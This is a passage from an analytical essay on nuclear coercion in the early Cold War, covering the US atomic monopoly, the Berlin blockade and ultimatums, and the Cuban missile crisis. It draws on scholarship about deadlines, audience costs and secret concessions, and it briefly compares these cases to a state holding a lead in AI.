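The shortage of bombs is part of the explanation. If each of the thirteen bombs the United States had in 1947 had killed 70,000 people, a common estimate of the deaths at Nagasaki, the total would have been about 900,000. The Soviet Union had just won a war with Germany in which it lost some 27 million people. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender.

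Yet Soviet policy did not soften as the American stockpile grew. Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, when the Americans had about four times as many bombs as the year before. Even 170 bombs may have been too few to change his mind, and several thousand might have done so, but we cannot tell from the years of monopoly.

The Soviet army was another obstacle. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million by 1947, and no force in Western Europe could have stopped a determined Soviet advance. The Harmon committee thought that the atomic attack would not seriously weaken such an advance. The Soviet Union therefore had a rough substitute for a second strike, since its army could have survived the bombing and overrun the countries that the United States most wanted to protect. This helps explain American caution, but it explains less about why Stalin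 would not compromise in London, where nobody was threatening to attack him.

Stalin's decision to show no fear is a better explanation for that. In September 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and that there were too few of them to decide a war. He may have been less calm than he sounded. Holloway found that he worried about the bomb's effect on the balance of power, and his crash programme to build one also suggests this. Holloway concludes that the bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because it did not want to look weak. If so, the monopoly helped the United States deter the Soviet Union but made it harder to compel Soviet concessions.

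Washington also never tied its demands to the bomb. Byrnes joked about it, the note on Iran expressed a hope, and Baruch named no penalty for refusal. The record therefore shows what merely having the bomb could achieve, but it is little evidence of what an open nuclear threat would have done. The Americans had reasons not to make one. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, argue that nuclear threats for offensive purposes fail because nobody believes them. A threat by Truman to destroy Kiev over the membership of the Romanian cabinet would have been hard to believe, and carrying it out would not have improved the cabinet.

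Truman also had moral doubts. When his budget director reminded him in October 1945 that he had an atomic bomb up his sleeve, Truman replied that he was not sure it could ever be used. Domestic politics also limited what he could offer in exchange for concessions. Even the cautious four-stage agreement that Byrnes brought back from Moscow angered senators.

Finally, both sides expected the monopoly to end, but they disagreed about when. In 1945 many Western soldiers and politicians thought the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb, according to a review of Holloway's book in the New York Review of Books. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. American leaders who believed they had plenty of time saw little need to press their demands while the monopoly lasted. Stalin was spending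 heavily to get a bomb sooner, which gave him good reason to resist until he had one.

### The case for attacking first

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would let no country outside its firm alliances build atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them. Destroying that capacity would have been brute force, because it did not require the Soviet Union to decide anything. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued instead for compellence, in which the West would threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. He was prepared for the threat to fail.

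Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that between 1949 and 1954 many American officials took the idea more seriously than earlier historians had recognized. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called in a public speech for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

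In a broadcast that September, Truman rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators. NSC 68, the strategy paper his advisers had written in April, called it morally repugnant to many Americans and also raised a military objection. An atomic attack would probably not make Moscow capitulate, and Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. Advocates of preventive war were right that an attack would be far more dangerous once the Soviet Union could reply in kind. But they had no good answer for what the United States would do after attacking, with Soviet troops in Paris and a country of nearly 200 million people to occupy.

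### A thin monopoly

Later cases give some reason to doubt that a stronger American monopoly would have worked. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, reviews Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of 210 demands backed by a threat of military force between 1918 and 2001. States with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons. Britain could not persuade Argentina to leave the Falklands in 1982, and the United States could not persuade Iraq to leave Kuwait in 1990, although both had far larger arsenals than Truman's.

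These percentages rest on few successes. Nuclear-armed states had only ten in total, and three of those were the same demand on Serbia, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. Nuclear powers may also save their threats for stubborn opponents, which would lower their success rate. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal find, by contrast, that nuclear states usually prevail in crises with non-nuclear ones, and Trachtenberg thinks that American nuclear advantages mattered a good deal in the early Cold War. Still, it is hard to find a case in which a nuclear monopoly alone made a determined government give up something it valued highly.

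An AI leader would be worse off than Truman in one important way, because its rival could destroy the leader's cities, whereas Stalin could threaten only America's allies. But the bomb was also unusually hard to use as leverage, because the Americans could not apply it in small degrees. A lead in AI might also give a government things to sell, withhold or switch off, and the years from 1945 to 1949 offer very little evidence of how much leverage those would provide.

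## Berlin, 1948–1961: blockade, ultimatum and wall

After the Second World War the victors divided Germany into four occupation zones and Berlin into four sectors. The American, British and French sectors, which together became West Berlin, lay more than a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone. The Western troops there could not have held out for long against the Soviet army. From 1948 to 1961 the Soviet Union repeatedly tried, mostly without success, to use the city's exposed position to win concessions.

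In each crisis, a lot depended on which side had to make the next dangerous move. That side carried what strategists call the burden of escalation, meaning it had to either risk starting a war or accept the situation as it was.

### The blockade and the airlift

In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones and were preparing to set up a West German state. On June 24 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. The city's roughly two million people had enough food for about five weeks and enough coal for six. In August Stalin told the Western ambassadors that he would lift the blockade if their governments withdrew the new currency from Berlin. He also wanted them to postpone the plans for a West German government. Both demands were compellent, and Stalin made them of the United States at a time when it had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union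 did not.

*Arms and Influence* compares a blockade to a landlord turning off a tenant's water and electricity and waiting for him to leave, because throwing him out by force would provoke a fight. Nobody gets hurt on the first day, and the landlord never has to decide to do something terrible. Soviet troops likewise had only to stay at their barriers. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy up the motorway, but Washington refused because the convoy might have had to shoot first.

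The Western powers sent aircraft instead. In 1945 the four occupying powers had agreed in writing on three air corridors to Berlin, but they had no written agreement on the roads. A plane could use a corridor without forcing its way through, so the Soviet Union could stop it only by escalating and attacking an unarmed aircraft. Soviet pilots sometimes flew dangerously close to the transports but never shot one down.

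Few people expected an airlift to feed and heat a large city through the winter. Planners thought Berlin needed about 4,500 tons of supplies a day, and by April 1949 the planes were bringing in nearly 8,000. In all they carried about 2.3 million tons in some 278,000 flights. The Western powers had also stopped their zones' trade with the Soviet zone, which hurt industry there.

Stalin lifted the blockade on May 12, 1949, after almost eleven months. In return the West ended its own trade restrictions and agreed to a meeting of foreign ministers, which settled nothing. West Germany adopted its constitution the same month.

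The American bomb may have helped deter Stalin from attacking the airlift. In July 1948 Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic weapons. Downes and Glaser treat this episode as nuclear deterrence and leave it out of their list of compellent threats. Stalin may have held back because he feared the bomb or because he did not want to be the one who started a war by shooting down a cargo plane. It is hard to know how much each reason mattered.

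### Khrushchev's six months

By 1958 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and had recently shown that it could build long-range missiles. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called West Berlin a bone in his throat. East Germans could easily leave through the city, and about ten thousand were arriving there every month that autumn, according to *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (George and Smoke, 1974). NATO had also decided to station nuclear-armed missiles in Europe, including West Germany.

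On November 27, 1958, the Soviet Union sent notes to the three Western powers and the West German government. It proposed to make West Berlin a "free city", on terms that would have put it largely under East German control. If there was no adequate agreement within six months, Moscow would let East Germany control the routes to the city. Since East Germany might then close them, this was a threat of another blockade.

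George and Smoke reconstruct how Khrushchev wanted the West to see its position. Once East Germany had closed the routes, the West could accept the loss or try to reopen them with conventional forces. The much stronger Soviet forces in the area would defeat any such attempt. The West would then have to accept the loss after all or use nuclear weapons, and he claimed that it could no longer win a nuclear war. At every stage the West would have to make the more dangerous move. *The Art of Commitment* repeats a story in which Khrushchev, reminded that Berlin was not worth a war to him either, replied, "No, but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

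This was a shrewd account of what might happen after the routes closed, but Khrushchev had to close them first. Until then the Western powers could stay in Berlin and keep sending trucks to the checkpoints. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had even suggested that the Western powers might deal with East German officials as agents of the Soviet Union. The East Germans would be changing the status quo if they stopped the trucks, and the handover would have achieved little if they let them through.

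The Soviet Union could not easily seize the city either, because about 12,000 Western soldiers were stationed there, 7,000 of them American. Schelling wrote that they were there to die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop with them. George and Smoke add that the garrisons were large enough to rule out a quick, ambiguous takeover, so a Soviet attack would have to be big enough for everyone to recognise it.

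Strategists call such a force a tripwire, and some doubt that tripwires work. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues that the historical evidence often doesn't support the idea, according to Gleditsch's note on Reiter's book. Reiter also finds essentially no cases in which brinkmanship led to successful coercion, and Khrushchev's failure in Berlin fits that finding. The garrison's effect is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have attacked the city if it had no garrison.

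### How the deadlines lapsed

Khrushchev began to soften his deadline two days after sending the notes, when he said privately that the six months might apply only to the start of negotiations. His deputy Anastas Mikoyan said the same in public in January. The foreign ministers of the four powers met in Geneva in May 1959. The deadline expired on May 27, when Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, was in Washington for Dulles's funeral.

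Khrushchev's threat still nearly won him concessions. In Geneva the Western powers offered to cap their garrisons, keep nuclear weapons out of West Berlin and restrain propaganda and spying in both halves of the city. Gromyko wanted an interim agreement, at first for one year and later for eighteen months, that would have left in doubt the West's right to stay after it expired. The ministers could not agree. That September Khrushchev visited the United States and dropped the time limit, and Eisenhower accepted further talks on Berlin. They planned to continue the talks at a summit in Paris in May 1960, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

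George and Smoke think that a threatened blockade suited Khrushchev better than a real one would have. The blockade of 1948 had united the Western allies. The threat of another might instead frighten voters into pressing their governments to negotiate, and the governments might quarrel over how much to offer. American deterrence therefore kept the Soviet Union from moving against Berlin, but not from threatening to.

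Khrushchev tried again in June 1961, when he met the new US president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna. He said he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year. He claimed the treaty would end the West's rights in Berlin and give East Germany control of the access routes. In July Kennedy announced that he would ask Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence and call up reservists. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, opened talks with Gromyko in September.

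On October 17 Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that he would not insist on signing the treaty by December 31 if the West showed it was ready to settle. He never signed one that ended Western rights. His argument had depended partly on the claim that Soviet missiles cancelled out American nuclear superiority, but by September American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had only ten to twenty-five launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

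Downes and Glaser count the ultimatums of 1958 and 1961 as two failed nuclear compellent threats. Khrushchev's stated threat was deterrent, since he said he would retaliate if the West used nuclear weapons first, but he backed his demands with nuclear activity. The Soviet Union carried out more than twenty nuclear tests between September and November 1958 and stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany, and it carried out about fifty more tests in the autumn of 1961. Downes and Glaser also point out that Khrushchev was trying to create a situation in which the West's best remaining option would be nuclear escalation, against which he promised to retaliate.

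Whether the Berlin crises were a Soviet success depends partly on what Khrushchev wanted. The historian Adam Ulam thought his main aim was to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. West Germany never acquired its own, so one could say he succeeded. Downes and Glaser find little support for Ulam's reading in the main histories, and Khrushchev clearly did not get what he had publicly asked for.

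### Why a demand needs a deadline

If Khrushchev had set no deadline, the West could have considered his demand indefinitely. In his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Soviet delegate that he would wait for an answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this dramatic but very bad strategy, because the Soviet Union could use the time to finish its missile sites.

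Waiting can also hurt the compeller. East Germany kept losing workers while Khrushchev negotiated. A compeller whose military or technological lead is shrinking has a similar reason to hurry.

A blockade needs no announced deadline, because the target's supplies will run out unless someone can replace them, as the airlift did in Berlin. Khrushchev's ultimatum did need a deadline, and he allowed a generous six months. That gave the West time to leave, but also to consult, hold conferences and strengthen its forces.

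A deadline also shows everyone whether the compeller meant what it said. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the West saw a 50 percent chance that Khrushchev was serious, and that he would act on any given deadline 80 percent of the time if he was serious and never if he was bluffing. The West would then have seen a 40 percent chance that he would act on his first deadline. Once he had let it pass, the West should have lowered the chance that he was serious to 17 percent, and the chance that he would act on the next deadline to 13 percent. After two lapses, the chance that he would act on a third deadline would be about 3 percent.

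Letting a deadline pass does less damage to a compeller's credibility if it has a good excuse. Suppose there was an even chance that Khrushchev was serious, and that if serious he would have acted on a deadline only half the time, because he might prefer to pursue promising talks. The chance of action would then fall from 25 percent to 17 percent after one lapse. So a compeller that has to extend a deadline should try to get something in return, even if it is only a conference. The target also has a reason to offer talks, since each round makes it easier for the compeller to let the date pass.

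Governments may not reason like this. The political scientist Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argues that British and American officials took Soviet threats over Berlin more seriously as time went on, although Khrushchev kept backing down. In his view, they paid more attention to growing Soviet power than to missed deadlines. Downes and Glaser think American officials doubted the Soviet threats in both crises. Kennedy's military build-up shows that he did not dismiss the second ultimatum, but he could have prepared for an attack he thought unlikely. A missed deadline probably weakens the next one but does not make it worthless.

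### What ultimatums achieve

Tim Sweijs, a researcher at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, has assembled a dataset of 87 ultimatums from 1920 to 2020, including Khrushchev's. He counts a threat as an ultimatum if it has a specific demand, a deadline and a promise of violent punishment. The targets complied in almost half the cases, according to the centre's summary of the results, *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*. Other studies have found a success rate of about 35 percent for compellence in general, and Sweijs argues that ultimatums work far more often than scholars had assumed.

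This success is a poor guide to how ultimatums would fare against a nuclear-armed target. Many of the ultimatums date from the 1920s and 1930s, before nuclear weapons existed. Sweijs also finds that when a dispute escalated, the side that had issued the ultimatum usually got what it demanded. If it won by fighting, that method would be much less useful against a country that can destroy its cities.

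Sweijs sorts ultimatums into dictates, conditional declarations of war, bluffs and brinkmanship. Khrushchev's look like a mixture of bluff and brinkmanship. He was probably unwilling to fight for West Berlin, but he hoped the West would be too worried about an accidental war to test whether he would.

The deadline itself may also have mattered less than it seems. Using a mathematical model of crisis bargaining, the political scientists Mark Fey and Brenton Kenkel showed that however complicated the negotiations, some single take-it-or-leave-it offer would lead to the same risk of war and the same division of benefits. If states bargain as well as they can, those that issue ultimatums should do no better or worse than those that negotiate in other ways. Fey and Kenkel's analysis of real crises supports this. States may simply issue ultimatums when they already have a strong position, and Khrushchev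 did not have one.

### The Wall

While Khrushchev waited for the West to respond to his second ultimatum, East Germans were leaving in large numbers. About 30,000 people fled in July 1961 alone, many of them young and skilled. Most went through Berlin, where they could still cross from the Soviet sector to the Western ones by train or on foot.

In the early hours of August 13, 1961, East German police and soldiers began closing the crossing points and stringing barbed wire between the two halves of the city. They soon replaced much of the wire with a wall, which they built on their own side of the line. They did not interfere with the Western garrisons or their supply routes. After that, far fewer refugees reached the West.

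The barrier would stay unless Western troops entered East Berlin and tore it down in front of the Soviet army. The Soviet Union had finally put the burden of escalation on the West, without demanding anything from it.

The building of the Wall was a fait accompli, in which a state takes what it wants at once and leaves its opponent to escalate or accept the loss. States have gained territory this way more often than by threatening its owner. The Wall took no territory, but it ended free movement within a city that the four powers were supposed to govern together. Like the bombing of Osirak, it was closer to brute force than to coercion.

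Moscow had good reason to expect the West to accept the Wall. In his July speech Kennedy had promised to defend West Berlin and the routes to it, but not movement between the two halves of the city. Schelling thought that the Western commitment to the city as a whole was weak or ambiguous, and that the Soviet Union probably expected the West to choose the lenient interpretation. He suggested that the Wall might never have gone up if the West had somehow obliged itself in advance to knock it down. Kennedy reportedly told an aide that a wall was not a very nice solution but was "a hell of a lot better than a war".

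Accepting the Wall was also much easier than obeying the ultimatum. If the Western powers had left the city, everyone would have seen them give in to a threat and abandon two million people, and they would have had to wonder what Khrushchev would demand next. Accepting the Wall only required them to stay where they were and protest. West Berliners were angry that the Western powers did no more, and Kennedy sent about 1,500 extra soldiers along the motorway to reassure them, whom the Soviet Union let through.

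The Wall gave the Soviet Union only part of what it wanted. It stopped the refugees, but West Berlin remained a Western outpost deep inside East Germany, and Khrushchev kept his year-end deadline in place for another two months. The Wall did not end the danger either. In October East German police began asking American officials in civilian clothes for their papers before letting them into East Berlin. Clay, who had returned as Kennedy's representative, sent tanks to the crossing known as Checkpoint Charlie, and the Soviet Union sent its own. They faced each other for about sixteen hours before the Soviet tanks pulled back a short distance and the American tanks did the same. The Western garrisons stayed in Berlin until 1994, almost five years after the Wall had opened.

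## Cuba, 1962: a demand that was met

On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove the nuclear missiles it had secretly brought to Cuba. Six days later Khrushchev agreed. This is the best-known case of a nuclear-armed state giving up something it held because another state threatened it. Kennedy also made concessions in return for the withdrawal, and he and his advisers hid the most awkward one.

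### Missiles under the palm trees

In May 1962, Khrushchev thought of sending the missiles to Cuba. Cuban exiles backed by the CIA had failed to overthrow Fidel Castro the year before, and he expected the Americans to try again. He also resented the Jupiter missiles that the United States had stationed in Turkey and Italy, within range of Soviet cities.

*Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) uses Soviet party and military records, some declassified in 2022, to show how badly Moscow planned the operation. The plan called for 60 missiles and about 44,000 troops. The commander of the Soviet missile forces visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Officers who surveyed the sites in July found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart, too far apart to hide the missiles. Their warning apparently never reached Khrushchev,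 who still expected to present the Americans with a fait accompli.

Kennedy had meanwhile committed himself by saying in early September that any shipment of offensive weapons would raise "the gravest issues", as he later reminded Khrushchev (Kennedy 1962, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). The first missiles arrived on September 9. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on October 14, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later.

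### The quarantine and the one-day limit

Many of Kennedy's advisers wanted to use brute force and bomb the missiles, but nobody could promise him that the bombers would destroy all of them, and the attack would certainly have killed Soviet soldiers. He chose a naval blockade that would stop only weapons, and called it a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. As in the Berlin blockade, the other side would have to make the next dangerous move.

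Kennedy's speech of October 22 also contained a deterrent nuclear threat. He said the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". *The Art of Commitment* points out that this contradicted his own policy of keeping a response in proportion to the attack. Schelling still thought that saying it must have made all-out war somewhat more likely if a single missile went off. Kennedy never said he would use nuclear weapons if the missiles simply stayed in Cuba.

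Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back, but the quarantine could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. On October 25 the State Department's intelligence chief warned that Moscow wanted the quarantine lifted and the missiles left in place (Hilsman 1962, *Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay*). Soviet crews kept working. According to Radchenko and Zubok, the first site was ready on October 20 and all 24 launchers were ready by the night of October 27. Kennedy did not know that the warheads were stored 70 to 300 miles from the launchers and that moving them there would have taken most of a day.

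The United States therefore had to threaten something worse than a blockade. It prepared to invade Cuba and raised the alert level of its nuclear forces twice, reaching DEFCON 2, one step short of the highest, on October 24. Downes and Glaser note that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw the missiles before he heard about DEFCON 2. By the morning of October 25 he believed he could not keep them without a war. The news seems instead to have affected what he asked for in return. After it arrived, he wrote to Kennedy asking only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When no attack came, he decided he could ask for more, and on October 27 he publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

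That day neither leader fully controlled his own forces. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and Blanton points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* that the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Castro appalled Khrushchev by urging him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded.

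That evening Kennedy replied to Khrushchev and released the text to the press. Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, asked first for work on the bases to stop and for the weapons to be "rendered inoperable" under United Nations arrangements. He also sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

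Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported Kennedy's warning that the United States would get rid of the bases, by bombing them if it had to. If it did, Kennedy said, the Soviet Union would hit back somewhere in Europe, and millions of Americans and Russians would die. He added, as if in passing, that some of the generals were "itching for a fight". He wanted an answer the next day, but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum".

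In Robert Kennedy's own, blunter account, which the National Security Archive reprints beside the cable, he told Dobrynin that if the Soviet Union did not remove the bases, "we would remove them". In both versions, Khrushchev had about a day to respond, whereas he had given the West six months to leave Berlin. That was too little time to organise a conference or reply through diplomats, so Moscow radio broadcast his reply on October 28. Dobrynin received his instructions an hour and a half after the announcement (Dobrynin 1962).

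### The price

The United States publicly promised to lift the quarantine and not to invade Cuba, and privately promised to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. When Dobrynin raised the subject of the missiles, Robert Kennedy told him that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but needed four or five months and could say nothing publicly. NATO had formally approved the missiles, and he feared that announcing their removal would tear the alliance apart.

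The Jupiters were obsolete and easy to destroy, and the United States replaced them with submarines in the Mediterranean. Turkey's defence minister still complained that their removal would leave his country alone, according to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Washington offered Turkey earlier delivery of fighter-bombers, and also removed Italy's Jupiters to make the change look like modernisation. The US air force dismantled the missiles in April 1963 under the code name Pot Pie. The air force's leaders did not know about the deal, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

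The United States never formalised the public promise, because Kennedy had made it conditional on United Nations inspection, which Castro refused. After Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles, Kennedy also insisted that he take back his Il-28 bombers, and kept the quarantine in place until Khrushchev gave in on November 20. Kennedy could argue that his original demand had covered every weapon "capable of offensive use". But to Khrushchev the demand for the bombers must have looked much like the second mile in Schelling's example, since he was being asked for more after he had started to comply.

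### Who knew

Nine American officials knew about the promise to remove the Jupiters, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed his letter back on October 30. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* that Robert Kennedy said such a document might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. Khrushchev had to settle for a spoken promise, and Robert Kennedy reminded Dobrynin that the president had kept an earlier one, to withdraw some American troops from Thailand.

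The president began denying the deal within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* quotes him telling Truman "We rejected that" about the proposed trade, and he told Eisenhower much the same. Rusk and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, denied it to Congress. But Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that almost every official he met assumed there had been an agreement.

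Evidence of the promise came out slowly. Khrushchev's memoirs described it in 1974. In 1980 the historian Barton Bernstein used newly declassified American papers in *Cuban Missile Crisis* to show that Kennedy had privately offered at least a hedged promise. The first authoritative American admission came at a 1989 conference in Moscow, where Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, confessed that while editing Robert Kennedy's memoir for publication he had cut a passage that made the deal explicit.

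Secrecy helped Kennedy much more than it helped Khrushchev. With congressional elections nine days after the settlement, Kennedy did not have to defend trading away an ally's missiles under threat. Radchenko and Zubok argue that Khrushchev wanted to present the arrangement to his inner circle as an exchange, and so wanted Robert Kennedy to call it an "agreement". Outside that circle, Khrushchev could point only to the promise about Cuba. The Moscow Times' *How JFK Beat Khrushchev in Cuban Missile Crisis* observes that the world saw no connection between the Soviet retreat and the missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years later, and Cuba was among their complaints.

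Khrushchev could have embarrassed Kennedy by revealing the deal. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that Robert Kennedy was to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it. That gave Khrushchev a reason to keep quiet at least until the Jupiters were gone.

### Audience costs

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the harm leaders suffer for backing down in public, whether the audience is voters, colleagues or foreign governments. James Fearon worked out the logic in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He started from the problem that a leader who would fight and a leader who is bluffing can both say they will fight, so the target learns little from words alone.

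Suppose a president would lose 10 by letting the missiles stay and 25 by fighting to remove them. He would rather let them stay, so if he privately threatens to fight, he is bluffing. If he makes the threat on television and would lose another 20 by breaking his word, he would lose 30 by letting the missiles stay, so he would rather fight. A president who would lose 100 by fighting would still back down. A public threat would only raise his loss from 10 to 30, so he has good reason not to make it. A public threat is therefore more believable than a private one, both because it makes some presidents willing to fight and because those who would back down anyway are less likely to make it.

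Publicity also makes it harder for the target to give way. If Khrushchev expected to lose 30 by standing firm and 15 by withdrawing quietly, he would withdraw. If surrendering publicly added 20 to his loss, he would lose 35 by withdrawing and would stand firm, even if he believed the threat.

In Fearon's model, these costs grow as a public crisis goes on, and the side whose costs grow faster is less likely to back down. If the crisis lasts long enough, both sides prefer fighting to backing down, so they fight. Fearon expected democracies to be better at signaling resolve, because voters can punish a leader who breaks his word.

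Kennedy seems to have felt this pressure. In a White House recording of October 16, he remarked that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had instead said it would not allow them, he thought doing nothing would now increase the danger. His September warnings probably made him more willing to confront Khrushchev than the missiles alone would have.

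It is less clear that they would have kept Kennedy from backing down. In 1987 Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had prepared a fallback in which the UN secretary-general would propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and Kennedy would accept. If Rusk remembered correctly, Kennedy was at least considering a public trade that he had good political reasons to avoid.

### Threats in private

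Shuhei Kurizaki, in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), modelled a compeller's choice between public and private threats. A private threat is less believable because the compeller can drop it unnoticed, but the target loses less by giving in to it. In the example above, Khrushchev would lose 15 by obeying a private demand and 35 by obeying a public one. Kurizaki found that this smaller loss can sometimes make private threats work as well as public ones.

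Some of Kennedy's advisers considered making the demand privately. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, suggested writing to Khrushchev before doing anything else. Others objected that Khrushchev could reply at length while his crews finished the missile sites. A compeller with little time may have to make its demand public, even if that makes the demand harder to accept.

Kurizaki argues that secrecy helps the target of a threat back down, but in October 1962 it mostly protected the United States, which was making the main demand. Khrushchev, the target, announced his surrender on the radio, while Kennedy hid what he had given in return. Khrushchev's demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey was also compellent, though, and Kennedy was its target. He agreed to it within a day on the condition that it stayed secret, and he might well have refused if he had had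 to do it openly.

### Do audiences really punish bluffing?

Several scholars doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, 2011) argues that leaders rarely make clear threats they cannot back out of, because they value their freedom to change course. It also argues that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches what a leader said earlier. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

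In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser questioned the evidence that democracies make more effective threats. They showed that many of the disputes used in earlier studies contained no compellent threat. When they looked at actual compellent threats, they found no democratic advantage.

These are serious objections, but audience costs would be hard to find in the historical record even if they are real, because leaders who fear them will avoid making threats that they might have to abandon. Kennedy's regret about his September warning is the kind of evidence that survives, and it shows only that he worried about these costs.

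Experiments avoid this problem by using invented crises. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) asked more than a thousand American adults to read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the empty threat, and higher still if he had moved or used troops before giving up. Many of those who disapproved said he had damaged the country's reputation.

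Tomz's result is good evidence that a president who bluffs loses some public approval. It does not establish how much a 16-point difference would matter compared with the danger of nuclear war, or that a foreign leader would recognize the political risk of bluffing and believe the threat because of it. Participants also never had to choose between a broken promise and a war that might kill them, and Americans in 1962 might have forgiven Kennedy quite easily for backing down.

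For *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked people in mainland China about an imaginary crisis with Japan over disputed islands, in which the Chinese government threatened force and then held back. Different groups read different reasons for holding back or alternatives to force, such as China's peaceful character, the harm that war would do to its economy, mediation by the United Nations, or economic sanctions on Japan. Several of these made backing down more acceptable to respondents. The result suggests that an authoritarian government facing a nationalist public has more room to retreat than it may claim, particularly if its opponent leaves it a creditable way to explain the retreat.

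Khrushchev could say that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and was removing them because the Americans had promised not to attack it. Castro, whom he had not consulted about the withdrawal, was furious, but Khrushchev did not need Castro's agreement to give this explanation.

### Why Khrushchev gave way

American forces could have overwhelmed the Soviet and Cuban forces on the island, and Khrushchev had no good way to defend it without nuclear weapons. By October 25 he believed the Americans might invade. Local superiority therefore made Kennedy's threat much easier to believe. Carrying out the threat was still risky, because the Soviet Union could respond in Berlin, where it had the local advantage. That advantage had not made the West leave Berlin, so there is some reason to doubt that local superiority decided the outcome in Cuba.

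The United States also had a large nuclear advantage. The Soviet Union could reach American territory with perhaps a few dozen long-range missiles and some bombers. Downes and Glaser think this advantage may have mattered more than usual because the crisis took Khrushchev by surprise. But they also say Kennedy's fear of what even a weakened Soviet force could do cancelled out much of it. In 1982 six of his former advisers, including McNamara and Bundy, wrote that the crisis showed how little nuclear superiority was worth. They had an interest in defending the restraint they had advised, but Kennedy's willingness to trade the Jupiters fits their view.

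Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, emphasise fear instead. They argue that Khrushchev had understood since the mid-1950s that nuclear war would be insane, and that whatever he said in a crisis, he would always find a way out before war began. This explains why he sought a settlement, but Kennedy sought one too. Their shared fear cannot easily explain why Khrushchev made the larger and more public concession. The American advantage in Cuba and in nuclear weapons may be part of the reason.

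Kennedy estimated that the odds of nuclear war had been "between one out of three and even", according to the Belfer Center. By Powell's formula, running a one-in-three risk would have made sense only if the stakes were worth at least a third as much to Kennedy as avoiding nuclear war. Missiles in Cuba can hardly have mattered that much, especially since Soviet missiles could already reach the United States from farther away. Kennedy may have been speaking loosely, or the crisis may have become far more dangerous than he intended.

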